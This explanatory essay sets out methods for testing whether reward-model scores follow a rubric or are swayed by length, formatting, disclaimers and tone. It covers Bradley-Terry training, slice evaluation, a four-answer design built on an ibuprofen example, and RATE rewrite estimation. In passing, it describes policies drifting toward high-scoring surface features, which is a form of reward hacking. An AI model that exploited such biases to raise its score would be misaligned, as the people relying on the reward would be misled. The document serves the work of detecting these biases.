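# Testing whether reward scores follow the rubric when length, formatting, citations, disclaimers and tone are held fixed

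## What a reward score is meant to measure, and what it may measure instead

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers of AI systems use the score to rank answers, or to train another model to write answers that score higher. They want the score to reflect how good the answer is by some standard. Often they have written that standard down as a rubric, which states what a good answer must do, usually as a list of weighted criteria. The score may also change with the answer's surface properties, such as its length, markup, citation-like strings, disclaimers or tone.

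In *RM-BENCH*, a benchmark for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which ties the thought experiment to quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong, and it scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

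Liu and colleagues attribute the high score to length. That is probably right, but the extra clause is also a true remark about physics, so a lenient reader might give it some credit, and one example can't separate the two explanations. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that the model predicts ratings for several attributes of an answer and adds them up with fixed weights borrowed from an NVIDIA reward model. NVIDIA lists the weights as 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The negative weight already penalises wordiness, which makes the high score odder. Unless the predicted verbosity fell when the sentence grew, the weighted sum of the other four ratings must have risen by enough to offset the penalty and add 0.19 to the score.

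### How a reward model learns its scores

A developer usually starts from a pretrained language model and adds a final layer that outputs a number. The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, with a person or another model having made the choice. The standard recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

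$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The loss function subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The lower the probability, the higher the loss. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, and the pairs scored in the wrong order influence the adjustment most.

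This formula includes neither the rubric nor the annotator's reason for choosing. It uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the loss. A score from a Bradley-Terry model is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

This makes the margin more useful than the raw score. The margin is the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. In the cat example, it is +0.01 against the answer with the one-word error and −0.18 against the longer wrong answer. If a Bradley-Terry model had produced those scores, the correct answer would have a 50.2% chance of winning the first comparison and a 45.5% chance of winning the second. URM-LLaMa-3-8B was trained on attribute ratings instead of with the Bradley-Terry loss, so its margins can't be converted to probabilities this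 way, but their signs still show which answer scored higher.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward score is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this model the policy, whether the score selects among its answers or trains it. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, so with the three cat answers as candidates it would return the longer wrong one even if its lead were only 0.001.

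In reinforcement learning the developer updates the policy itself so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting from a reference model (the policy as it stood before this training). Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write out the policy that strikes the best balance between the two:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

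Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so the size of a margin now matters as well as its sign. If $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the longer wrong answer's 0.18-point lead over the correct one multiplies the odds in its favour by about six. Lamparth and colleagues conclude more generally that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair and still produce different policies. Optimisation can also move a policy towards answers unlike those on which anyone checked the score.

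### Two ways a score can relate to a rubric

When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has unit tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Many tasks have no such check, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes rubrics as the usual way to extend reinforcement learning to them. A rubric can affect the score in two ways.

On the implicit route, annotators compare answers using written guidelines or criteria they have in mind, and record which answer they prefer. The reward model trains on those labels and never receives the criteria. Each label reduces a judgement about accuracy, relevance, completeness and other qualities to a single bit. Some researchers have tried to infer criteria from the recorded preferences. In a multimodal setting, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a language model to write rubrics that would explain those preferences, checks each rubric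 against the original choice, and merges them into one rubric for a judge to apply.

The explicit route uses a rubric grader, a language model that receives the rubric and judges the answer against it, often one criterion at a time. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains research agents, gives every prompt its own list of weighted criteria and combines the grader's verdicts into one score. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the system divides by 4. For factual criteria, the judge is instructed not to reward an answer for merely mentioning related topics. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run that used the grader's normalised score as the reward. The run's 402 prompts, split between training and validation, had about seven yes-or-no criteria each.

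A hypothetical rubric for the cat question might give 3 points for naming superposition, 1 for describing the sealed box with its radioactive atom, and 1 for saying the cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer earns all 5 points. Both wrong answers earn 2, and the extra clause earns nothing. A reward score that followed this rubric would be much higher for the correct answer than for either wrong one, and equal for the two wrong answers. URM-LLaMa-3-8B's scores differed by only 0.01 between the correct answer and a wrong one, but by 0.19 between the two wrong answers.

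Writing out the criteria should help, and *DR Tulu* argues that concrete items leave a judge less room for its own biases. But the judge still reads the whole answer, including any padding, and people who build these systems expect problems. The template for generating rubrics in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against criteria that a model could satisfy through keyword stuffing, excessive length or superficial coverage.

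A score can also follow a bad rubric faithfully. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests whether machine-written rubrics reward dishonest answers over an honest one when the evidence supplied can't settle the question. Whether a rubric is good therefore needs to be tested separately from whether the score follows it.

### Why preference labels leave the reward open

Suppose a reward model's score is $a \cdot q + b \cdot s$, where $q$ is quality by the rubric and $s$ is how elaborate the answer looks, and that in every training pair the chosen answer is one unit higher on both. The difference in scores is then $a + b$ for every pair, and the loss depends only on that sum. A model that scores only quality ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) therefore fits the labels exactly as well as one that scores only elaborateness ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) or one that weights the two equally ($a = b = 1/2$).

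The three models give different margins on a pair in which the better answer is one unit plainer. The margin is then $a - b$, which is 1 for the quality model, 0 for the mixture and −1 for the surface model. More training pairs of the earlier kind would not help to choose between the models. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

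In real preference data, some chosen answers are plainer than their rivals, and those pairs help to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. There may be few such pairs, though, and annotators make mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the imbalance in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. When only one answer had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. We can't tell from the labels whether the structured answers were better or the annotators just liked lists.

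Bharadwaj and colleagues then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) and compared the choices of reward models trained on Skywork with people's choices. Averaged over the five features, the reward models tended to prefer answers with the exaggerated feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people, if anything, mildly disliked them (−0.12).

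The results don't quite fit the idea that the reward models simply copied the annotators' preferences and exaggerated them. The training labels were more skewed on structure than on jargon, where they were close to even. Yet the models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases on structure, and more than half the time on jargon. Counting surface properties in the training labels therefore looks like a poor way to predict which of them a reward model will rely on, though five features are too few to settle much.

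Part of the explanation may be the model that the developer started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference between the two families reappeared and persisted. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a smaller effect of the same kind, in which reward models tend to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do. Where the preference labels don't determine the reward, other influences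 do, and they may not match the rubric.

### How a good average can hide the failure

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy: the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } m_i > 0}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test pairs and $m_i$ is the margin on the $i$-th pair. Only the sign of the margin matters, so +0.01 counts as much as +5. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gets 50% on the two cat pairs that compare the correct answer with a wrong one.

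Accuracy has a more serious weakness when the test pairs resemble the training pairs. In a set of 1,000 test pairs, for example, the better answer might be the more elaborate one in 900 and the plainer one in the other 100.

| Invented scorer | Correct where form and quality agree (900 pairs) | Correct where they disagree (100 pairs) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the more elaborate answer | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
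| Leans heavily on surface form | 855 | 20 | 87.5% |
| Follows the rubric, with errors unrelated to form | 792 | 88 | 88.0% |

The scorer that does not use the rubric ranks first. The other two are half a point apart overall, but 68 points apart on the pairs where form and quality favor different responses. Anyone choosing a reward model by the last column would learn almost nothing about whether its scores follow the rubric.

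The remedy is to report a separate score for those 100 pairs as a slice, which is a subset of evaluation items defined by a stated property. An overall average can hide large differences between categories. In the RewardBench figures that Lou and colleagues give, a reward model called FsfairX scores 84.4 overall, the mean of four categories that include ordinary chat (99.4) and a set of harder chat comparisons (65.1). The version of URM that Lou and colleagues built from FsfairX scores slightly lower on ordinary chat (96.9) and much higher on the harder set (78.7).

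A 34-point gap between two categories is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that FsfairX was scoring surface form. The hard comparisons use different prompts and answers from the easy ones, and any of those differences could account for the drop. Attributing the drop to length or markup requires pairs of answers in which someone has deliberately varied the form and kept the quality the same.

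## Designing a slice: varying rubric quality and surface form separately

Evaluators can build such pairs from four answers to the same prompt. Two answers are better by the rubric than the other two, and at each level of quality one answer has the surface property under test and one doesn't. The reward model scores all four, and the evaluators compare the scores in pairs. They repeat this over many prompts with the same surface property to make a slice.

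Take the question "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" Lisinopril is a medicine for high blood pressure. The NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists ibuprofen among the painkillers that may affect how it works. Patient.info's *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?* advises people on lisinopril against taking ibuprofen regularly and describes paracetamol as generally safer. According to Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, anyone on blood pressure medicine who wants an anti-inflammatory should check with a doctor or pharmacist first. A short invented rubric can draw on that advice:

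| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen regularly with lisinopril | 2 |
| Names paracetamol as generally the safer painkiller | 1 |
| Tells the reader to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen | 2 |

A general statement such as "I am not a doctor" scores no points under the third criterion because it contains no instruction for the reader.

### Sorting surface properties by the rubric

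The evaluator first reads the rubric and decides whether it requires, forbids or leaves open each surface property. Only the properties left open are nuisance properties. No criterion in the ibuprofen rubric concerns length, bold text or general disclaimers, so none of these should affect the score on this prompt. Advice to ask a pharmacist sounds cautious, as a disclaimer does, but it earns 2 points, so the score should rise when an answer includes it. An evaluator who counted every cautious sentence as a disclaimer would mistake that rise for a bias.

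The same property can belong to a different class on the next prompt:

| Surface property | What the rubric has on it | Class for that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Table | "Compares the three phone plans in a table" | Required |
| Table | "Works when a voice assistant reads it aloud" | Forbidden |
| Extra length | "Answers in no more than two sentences" | Forbidden |
| Named source | "Names the guideline behind the recommended dose" | Required |
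| Named source | No criterion | Irrelevant |

Some criteria affect surface form indirectly. "Covers all six steps" makes a good answer longer, but the rubric gives no credit for length itself, so an evaluator can test length with padding that adds no steps. "Is easy to follow" is harder to separate from formatting, because headings might make an answer easier to follow. Unless whoever wrote the rubric can say whether headings should earn credit, that prompt is better left out of a formatting slice.

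Small changes to a prompt can also change the sorting. *MetaRubric* (2026), which concerns rewards for rubric-based reinforcement learning, pairs a task with a version that changes one fact and has a language model label what happens to each criterion. A criterion may stay the same, need a different answer, change in weight or drop out, and the new fact may also add a criterion. If the person asking about ibuprofen adds "my pharmacist has already said it's fine for a day or two", the third criterion probably drops out. Advice to ask a pharmacist would then earn nothing, and the evaluator would have to sort that advice again.

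Under Lamparth and colleagues' statistical definition, a feature is spurious, roughly, if an answer's expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are known. The definition is relative to the data under audit, and they point out that it can class length as relevant when length and true reward are correlated in that data. Longer answers often contain more of what a rubric rewards. For designing a slice, the rubric is the better guide to which features are spurious, because the evaluator will deliberately break that correlation.

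### Building the four answers

The evaluator then picks one criterion and one nuisance property. For the ibuprofen question these could be the pharmacist criterion and the general disclaimer. All four answers contain the same two sentences: "Avoid taking ibuprofen regularly with lisinopril. Paracetamol is generally safer." They differ in what surrounds them:

| | Plain form | Elaborate form |
|---|---|---|
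| **Better (5 points)** | **BP:** the shared sentences, then "Ask a pharmacist before you take any ibuprofen." | **BE:** "I am not a doctor; this is only general information." Then the text of BP. |
| **Worse (3 points)** | **WP:** the shared sentences, then "Read the leaflet before you take any ibuprofen." | **WE:** the same disclaimer, then the text of WP. |

The worse answer replaces "Ask a pharmacist" with "Read the leaflet". Both have three words and 16 characters, so length stays the same when quality changes. Deleting the pharmacist sentence would have been simpler, but it would also have made the worse answer shorter. The disclaimer is word for word the same in BE and WE, so it doesn't vary with quality either. Two elaborate answers written from scratch would probably have differed in other ways too.

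Advice to read the leaflet earns no credit under the rubric, which is the standard here, though the advice is decent and some readers may think the worse answer is nearly as good. An evaluator who wants a starker contrast can build another four answers around the first criterion, replacing "Avoid taking ibuprofen regularly" with "You can take ibuprofen regularly". If a reward model's score responds to that change but not to the one involving the pharmacist, it follows only part of the rubric.

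Four answers make six pairs. In four of the pairs one answer is better than the other, and these give the margins. Suppose again that the score is $a \cdot q + b \cdot s$, with quality and elaborateness each differing by one unit between the cells:

| Pair | Better answer minus worse answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same-surface, both plain | BP − WP | $a$ |
| Same-surface, both elaborate | BE − WE | $a$ |
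| Aligned | BE − WP | $a + b$ |
| Opposed | BP − WE | $a - b$ |

The remaining two pairs, BE against BP and WE against WP, match on quality and differ only in form, so under the formula both differences equal $b$. Real scores won't fit the formula exactly. For example, the disclaimer might add more to a weak answer than to a strong one. The evaluator can see this with all four scores. Elaborateness can also have more than two levels. Liu and colleagues use three forms in RM-BENCH, which gives nine pairings of a better answer with a worse one.

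We learn much less from a single pair in which the better answer has the plainer form. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. The correct answer is short and plain. The other includes a made-up "autumn hormone", along with bold text, several paragraphs and a cheerful opening. The reward model FsfairX gave the correct answer −3.0468 and the wrong one −3.0312, a margin of about −0.016.

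In the formula, $a - b$ is slightly below zero. FsfairX may have given the correct answer a lot of credit for being right and the wrong one slightly more for its form, or it may have responded weakly to both correctness and form. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to score the hormone story in plain prose and the correct explanation in the elaborate form. Even then, the elaborate form differs in length, bold text, paragraphing and tone at once, so the scores would show only their combined effect, and it is better to vary one property per slice.

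### Invariance and sensitivity

A score that follows the rubric has to be both invariant and sensitive. Invariance means the score stays roughly the same when only a nuisance property changes, so BE should score about the same as BP, and WE about the same as WP. Sensitivity means the score rises when only rubric quality rises, so BP should score higher than WP, and BE higher than WE.

A model that gave every answer a 3 would be perfectly invariant but useless. Sensitivity alone isn't enough either. With $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, the better answer scores 1 point higher in both same-surface pairs but 4 points lower in the opposed pair.

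Researchers in language processing used both tests before anyone applied them to reward models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the output, and its directional tests make one that should push the output a known way. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines. It failed 34.6% of the directional tests that added a phrase such as "You are lame", which shouldn't make a tweet's sentiment more positive.

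Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed these tests from software engineering, where metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs. Neither test requires a correct answer for any single input. That suits reward models, because people can say that BP should score higher than WP and about the same as BE, even though nobody can say whether BP deserves a 2 or a 7.

The same-surface pairs derive more directly from contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to test examples that usually changed the correct label. In one dataset, a model judges whether a sentence about a pair of images is true. Changing "two" to "three" in a true sentence about two similar chow dogs face to face made it false. The edits are small to preserve any accidental cues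 in the original, so a model that relies on those cues gives the same answer as before. Accuracy fell by as much as 25% on some contrast sets.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports a large drop in accuracy in a related experiment, where a model had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples got 90.4% right on ordinary test examples and 54.3% when the premise had been revised to change the correct label.

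Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the opposite of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit changes the model's decision without changing the correct label. In the four-cell design, a disclaimer that changes the score is equivalent to an adversarial edit, and swapping the pharmacist for the leaflet is equivalent to a contrast set.

### When one requirement hides a failure of the other

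Research on classifiers gives a reason to check both requirements after trying to fix one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found networks that were too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too invariant to relevant ones. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that training classifiers to resist small irrelevant changes could make them more likely to miss changes that altered the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines the two failures formally and studies the trade-off between them. Reward models differ from these classifiers in many ways, so the trade-off may not be the same size. But training a reward model to ignore rewording could plausibly make it ignore a changed fact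 too.

An unresponsive grader looks stable, so its lack of sensitivity is easy to overlook. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) sampled 500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics come from clinicians, and took one criterion from each. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged both answers, and reversed its verdict as expected on only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs.

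Some of those failures may be due to Mistral-7B, which wrote the answers, rather than to the judge. It could easily have produced pairs that didn't differ as intended. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they did check the pairs qualitatively. Both models are also small and old, so the figure is a poor guide to how current graders perform. Still, a test that used only surface rewrites might well have made this judge look impressively consistent.

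Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. Reversing the criterion guarantees that surface form stays the same, because the answer doesn't change. This only works with a rubric grader, since a reward model trained on preference labels has no criterion to reverse.

Some recent methods for training reward models include one or both tests. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the invariance test. It replaces the chosen answer in a preference pair with a version that neutralises formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. It then records how far the margin moves and whether the new margin is negative. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would do perfectly on both measures, because its margin would always be zero. *DynaCF* also sets a pair's sensitivity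 to zero when no valid rewrite is available. An evaluator shouldn't copy that rule, because it would count untested prompts as passes.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models for both requirements. To teach sensitivity, they have a language model name the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. To teach invariance, they attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Reward models trained only on the sensitivity pairs were less robust than those also trained on ties, and this held for every method the researchers used to make the ties.

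The unrelated question could also serve as a quick test. None of the four ibuprofen answers helps someone who asked how to prune a rose bush, so a rubric for that question would presumably give them all zero, and something other than the rubric would have to explain any large difference between their scores. The test would be weak, because a reward model might give every irrelevant answer a similarly low score even if disclaimers strongly affect its scores for relevant ones.

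### Writing new answers or sorting existing ones

Four answers per prompt take time to write, and plenty of preference data already exists. An evaluator can instead measure a surface property in both answers of each existing pair, then put the pair in one slice if the preferred answer has more of the property and in another if it has less. Shinoda and colleagues cut RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, into slices this way. They used five simple measures, which the table applies to the ibuprofen answers:

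| Property | Measure | BP and WP | BE and WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters in the answer | 129 | 182 |
| Paragraphing | Double line breaks | 0 | 0 |
| Bold text | Double asterisks, the markup for bold | 0 | 0 |
| Exclamation | Exclamation marks | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap | Share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt | 28% | 21% |

The better and worse answers match on every measure, as they should. But the elaborate answers are 53 characters longer than the plain ones, so if BE outscores BP, the cause could be the disclaimer or the length. A third form can separate the two by replacing the disclaimer with a sentence that has exactly as many characters and earns no points: "Lisinopril is a medicine that lowers blood pressure." This keeps length equal, although word overlap is 23% instead of 21%.

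The measures are crude and miscount on some prompts. Double asterisks also mean "to the power of" in Python, and several programming languages use an exclamation mark for "not", so an evaluator should probably leave code out of these counts. There is no equally simple count for tone, or for distinguishing general disclaimers from cautious advice the rubric rewards.

Slices cut from existing data have the advantage of natural text, with the mistakes and habits of real answers, but they also keep whatever else varies with the measured property. In Shinoda and colleagues' results, FsfairX picked the preferred answer 95.1% of the time when it was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. This suggests a preference for length, but the prompts in the two groups may also differ, as with FsfairX's gap between ordinary and harder chat.

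Shinoda and colleagues tried a standard correction that subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer. The correction uses only length, yet it also raised FsfairX's accuracy from 75.6% to 86.6% on pairs in which the preferred answer had fewer paragraph breaks, and from 71.1% to 77.3% on pairs in which it had fewer exclamation marks. Perhaps FsfairX had been rewarding length, and the paragraph slice mostly reflected differences in length. Or perhaps it did reward paragraph breaks, and the length penalty canceled this because answers with more paragraphs tend to be longer. The slices can't distinguish between these explanations, but an evaluator could do so by inserting paragraph breaks into an answer and changing nothing else.

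Existing data may also contain very few of the pairs that matter most. Shinoda and colleagues tested nine model set-ups, and each scored either 66.67% or 100% on the slice in which the preferred answer has less bold text. Those scores are consistent with a slice of only three pairs, though the slice sizes aren't reported. An evaluator testing how a reward model treats bold text in worse answers will have to write more such pairs.

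When answers are constructed, a rewrite may change more than the writer intended, and the edited text may not resemble what a policy produces. Ribeiro and colleagues compare writing test cases from scratch with altering existing ones automatically. Writing from scratch works well for things that are rare or entangled with something else in the data, but it is slow and often covers few of the possible cases. Automatic changes are harder to design but then produce many cases at once. For the four-cell design, it makes sense to automate the surface edit where possible, since a program can insert the same disclaimer into a thousand answers. The edit that changes rubric quality needs someone who understands the question. Gardner and colleagues similarly leave easy changes to software and label-changing ones to experts.

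Gardner and colleagues also took their starting examples from existing test sets, which gives an evaluator some of the benefits of both approaches. An evaluator could take a real answer from the policy that the reward model will score, then make three edited versions by changing one criterion, one surface property, or both. With the original, that gives four answers that still read much like the policy's own. For many of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues produced roughly 1,000 altered examples in about a person-week. They advise against watching a model's outputs while making the edits, because the examples then drift towards that model's quirks. An evaluator comparing several reward models has even more reason to finish the answers before scoring any of them.

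## Checking that a rewrite changed only the intended property

A program can insert a disclaimer, but it can't make an answer friendlier, so for many surface properties evaluators ask a language model to do the editing. Suppose they ask for the plain ibuprofen answer, BP, in a warmer tone with nothing else changed. The model might return this invented example:

> Good question! It's best to go easy on ibuprofen while you're on lisinopril. Paracetamol is usually a safer bet. If you're unsure, a pharmacist can help.

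The tone is warmer, but the instruction to ask a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen has become an offer of help for people who feel unsure. That loses the 2 points for the third criterion. "Go easy on" is also weaker than "avoid taking regularly", so a strict grader might take off another 2. The answer has also grown from 129 to 153 characters. If a reward model scores this version lower, it may be penalising warmth or correctly following the rubric.

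Checking that a rewrite changed only the intended property is the weakest part of the design, because every later calculation treats the difference between two versions as the effect of that property. Adding more prompts doesn't help if the editor makes the same unwanted change each time. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. In one sample, the original answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", and GPT-4o was asked to make the answer more positive. It explained the Task Rabbit service instead, and the score from ArmoRM, a reward model, rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Srivastava and colleagues likewise accept that other properties may change along with the one they edit, as when a clearer answer is also longer.

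### Rewriting twice

In RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), an evaluator has a model change the property in a text, then change it back, and compares the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. If the model makes the same unintended changes to everything it rewrites, both texts in the comparison will contain them.

Reber and colleagues took film reviews that start with a vowel and added typos to 30% of the words. They then tested whether starting with a vowel affects the score from the reward model FsfairX, which it presumably shouldn't.

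| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The original starts with a vowel and scores 2.0 points below the rewrite that doesn't. The difference came from typos in the original, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked. The vowel doesn't explain the difference, because the two rewrites also differ in whether they start with a vowel, and their scores are equal.

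Let $w_i = 1$ if answer $y_i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the model's rewrite of $y$ to have it ($w = 1$) or lack it ($w = 0$). For each answer RATE computes

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\[4pt] R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

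and the estimated effect is the average of $\delta_i$. Reber and colleagues also average separately over the answers that had the property at the start and those that lacked it. The two averages can differ a lot, so an evaluator who cares about adding headings to plain answers shouldn't rely on the effect of removing them from formatted ones.

To see why the correction works, suppose the score is $f(w) + g(e)$, where $e$ stands for everything else the editor might alter, such as typos and layout. Write $e_0$ for those features in the original, $e_1$ after one rewrite and $e_2$ after two. For an answer that starts with the property, the two comparisons give

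$$\text{original} - \text{rewrite} = [f(1) - f(0)] + [g(e_0) - g(e_1)]$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = [f(1) - f(0)] + [g(e_2) - g(e_1)]$$

In the film review, $g(e_0) - g(e_1)$ is −2.0 and $g(e_2) - g(e_1)$ is zero. In general, $g(e_2) - g(e_1)$ averages zero if the editor, GPT-4o, has the same habits when adding the property as when removing it. It needn't fix every typo, as long as it fixes them equally often in both directions. The derivation also assumes that the score is a sum, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the property. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these two assumptions if scores are bounded and answers are sampled independently. The effects of unwanted edits cancel on average, but any single $\delta_i$ may still include them.

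The same idea applies to the four-cell design. If a language model writes BE and WE from BP and WP, the evaluator can have it rewrite BE and WE back to the plain form and use the results in place of BP and WP. All four answers then reflect the same model's writing habits, but the evaluator has to check them against the rubric again.

### When the unwanted edits don't cancel

Some unwanted edits are reversed along with the intended property in the second rewrite, so comparing the two rewrites doesn't remove their effect. In one sample from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o made a positive answer negative by turning a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it can't. The ArmoRM score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored both the positive tone and the original claim, and scored 0.109. The two rewrites differ by 0.070, almost the same as the 0.068 between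 the original and the first rewrite. RATE would attribute the whole 0.070 to sentiment, although the content had changed too.

A second rewrite can't always undo the first. When asked to make a helpful answer about treatments for anxiety less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that helpful again, it no longer had the original content and produced a request for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives helpfulness an effect of −0.007 on this answer. The simple comparison, between the original and the first rewrite, gives +0.117, which is surely closer to the truth.

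A rewrite meant to change only length can change other properties too. One answer explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The original has about 70 words and scores 0.113, the longer rewrite has 117 words and scores 0.127, and a shortened version of that rewrite has 56 words and scores 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length raises the score by 0.013, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it lowers the score by 0.011. The first rewrite repaired a garbled clause and the second kept the repair, so that edit cancels out when the two rewrites are compared, as intended. But the second also dropped a link that the first had kept. If GPT-4o tends to drop links when shortening and doesn't add them when lengthening, averaging won't remove the error.

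The property may also make no sense for some answers. When Reber and colleagues varied the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the final version was about whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size". They advise using only data for which the property is well defined.

Changing a property and then changing it back is also an easy way to check the rewrite. If the editor changed only that property, the second rewrite should restore the original scores. On a set of assistant conversations, the scores didn't return to their original values, which showed that GPT-4o had made other changes. A return to the original distribution would be less informative, because the degree example returned almost exactly to its original score even though the rewrite had reversed a factual claim.

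### What RATE finds in reward models

Reber and colleagues tested the method in three settings where they could predict the answer at least roughly. With the vowel reviews, they increased the share of misspelled words. As they did, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate. So did the naive estimate, which compares average scores for reviews that do and don't start with a vowel, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

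They then replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should hardly respond to length, and resampled the reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate rose sharply with the imbalance, RATE stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards. In the last test, they measured how ArmoRM responds to helpfulness while they made the helpful answers increasingly complex. RATE stayed close to constant while the naive estimate climbed. This shows that RATE is stable, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is right, because the true effect wasn't zero and nobody knew its value.

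I would give the most weight to the sentiment test, because the vowel test almost guarantees that the key assumption holds, since GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. Edits like the dropped link are harder cases.

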